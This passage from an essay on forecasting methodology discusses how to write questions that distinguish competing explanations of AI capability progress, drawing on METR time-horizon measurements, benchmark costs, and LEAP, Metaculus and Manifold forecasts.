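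The law question has the highest expected gain, but it barely separates verifiability from tacit knowledge because supporters of both expect a no. The laboratory question separates those two well. Every pair of explanations differs by at least 40 percentage points on at least one question. If the results were otherwise independent, all ten questions together would provide at most 1.2 bits of information, slightly less than is needed to narrow five equally likely explanations to two.

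### How good questions go wrong

A question writer who needs a clear answer will usually choose a benchmark that a program can score. Naam points out that this selects clearly defined tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. A set of these tasks, like the benchmark record behind verifier's law, has no hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so questions 2 and 3 use human readers despite the cost.

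Some measures become unreliable before the question resolves. In late 2025, a dozen METR staff forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and, with two fewer people answering, a 29% chance that it would pass 32. They also gave about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable figure to report, because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizon later passed 32 hours, but METR had to add longer tasks before anyone could measure models properly at that level.

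Extending such a test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. At the same rate, the same number of 580-hour tasks, the low end of the task-horizon forecast for the end of 2028, would cost about $18 million. A question can instead allow for a replacement test. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will use METR's updated tasks if they are a clear successor of comparable difficulty.

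The organisation that runs a test may also skip a model. In 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. The answer to a question about the highest horizon METR reports therefore depends partly on how much time METR's staff have. The question should specify how it resolves if nobody tests the leading model.

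Developers could make a field's work easier to check while a question is open. Suppose a company releases an accurate grader for legal advice in 2027, and models match senior lawyers a year later. Under the 2026 ratings, the result would count against the verifiability explanation, but its supporters could fairly object that the work had become easy to check. To avoid this dispute, supporters could state in advance two probabilities that models will match senior lawyers, perhaps 25% if J, the measure of a verifier's accuracy, stays below 0.6 and 70% if it rises above that. The question writer would then measure J on the same set of documents when the question opens and when it closes.

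A sudden rise in spending causes a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* found that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, and that most of those were cybersecurity or machine learning exercises. Solving one or two more of them would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, and a developer could buy similar tasks from a supplier. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to rank higher on METR's chart, but it notes that OpenAI had openly trained its Codex models in those skills. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher could affect question 8 in the same way. A yes should count in favor of the commercial-effort explanation only if METR's task had not also become easier to score.

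General improvement is harder to deal with because it affects everything. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Questions 2, 7 and 8 each use a single threshold, so faster progress makes a yes more likely under every explanation. If the five probabilities for question 8 rose to 60%, 75%, 50%, 85% and 90%, its expected gain would fall from 0.16 to 0.08 bits.

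Paired questions largely avoid this because both halves benefit from general progress, but they can still fail if an AI reaches the maximum score on one half first. If a laboratory AI found all 50 published faults, further progress could raise its score only on the unpublished ones, and the gap would close whichever explanation was right. The planted faults should therefore be hard enough that current systems miss at least half of each kind.

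### Questions that forecasters already ask

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the largest relevant survey, LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The panel answers new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers on science and medicine from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

One of its questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. This partly separated the verifiability explanation from the task-horizon explanation. Supporters of the first had reason to give a higher probability because a proof can be checked, while supporters of the second had reason to give a lower one because such problems take people years. The question would have been more informative if paired with one about an equally long project that no program could check, such as developing a new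 theory in history.

The panel's questions about time horizons are less useful for separating the explanations. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasts were too low, but this doesn't favour any of the explanations, since all five give reasons to expect fast progress in software. Traders on Manifold at one point gave a 70% chance that horizons would double in less than 4.5 months and a 5% chance that doubling would take more than seven. Their market separates fast and slow versions of the task-horizon explanation, but it doesn't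 separate that explanation from its rivals.

Questions about general AI combine too many kinds of work to separate the explanations. The institute's panel considered when AI would outperform a strong professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree this had happened before 2100, and 2050 as the median year if it did. The answer depends on the slowest occupation, and supporters of each explanation can name a different one. If the institute also asked which occupations would come last, a supporter of the verifiability explanation might name strategy consultants, and a supporter of data abundance might name workers whose jobs leave few records.

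The panel's scenario of rapid progress by 2030 has the same fault. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* describes it as one in which AI both outperforms people at software engineering and makes breakthroughs in treating cancer. Several of the explanations imply that AI will achieve the first well before the second, so a single probability for both leaves out the most useful information.

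The wording of such questions can also mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had misreported a question about how panellists would later judge AI progress. Experts could expect 23% of the panel to call progress rapid while being certain themselves that it will be moderate, so the 23% isn't necessarily the probability they give to rapid progress.

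Metaculus has similar questions. Its forecasters' median date for the first "weakly general" AI system is June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032, but a system must pass several unrelated tests to qualify. Metaculus also hosted a question about the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026. The index combines many benchmarks, so a general improvement could produce the same score as a large gain in one field.

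Its contests between professional forecasters and bots have been more informative, because they compare AI with people on one kind of work. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the bots' results against the professionals as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 points per question for the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Extrapolating those figures would have predicted a widening gap, but by the summer of 2026 the gap had almost closed. The institute's question about when AI would beat superforecasters on its benchmark, which Good Judgment discusses, also helped separate the explanations, since the strict reading of verifiability implied a late date and data abundance implied an early one. Now that AI has roughly drawn level, we can learn little more from these questions unless they move to conditional forecasts.

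The Forecasting Research Institute could separate the explanations much better if it also asked panellists which one they find most convincing. It could then compare how each explanation's supporters answer the questions on robotics, medicine and research that the panel has already covered. If supporters of verifiability and supporters of data abundance made the same forecast about legal advice in 2028, the institute would know two years early that the legal question would not help separate those two explanations. The institute has designed survey questions around an explanation before. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents a wave of questions written to test the idea that AI could speed up its own development.
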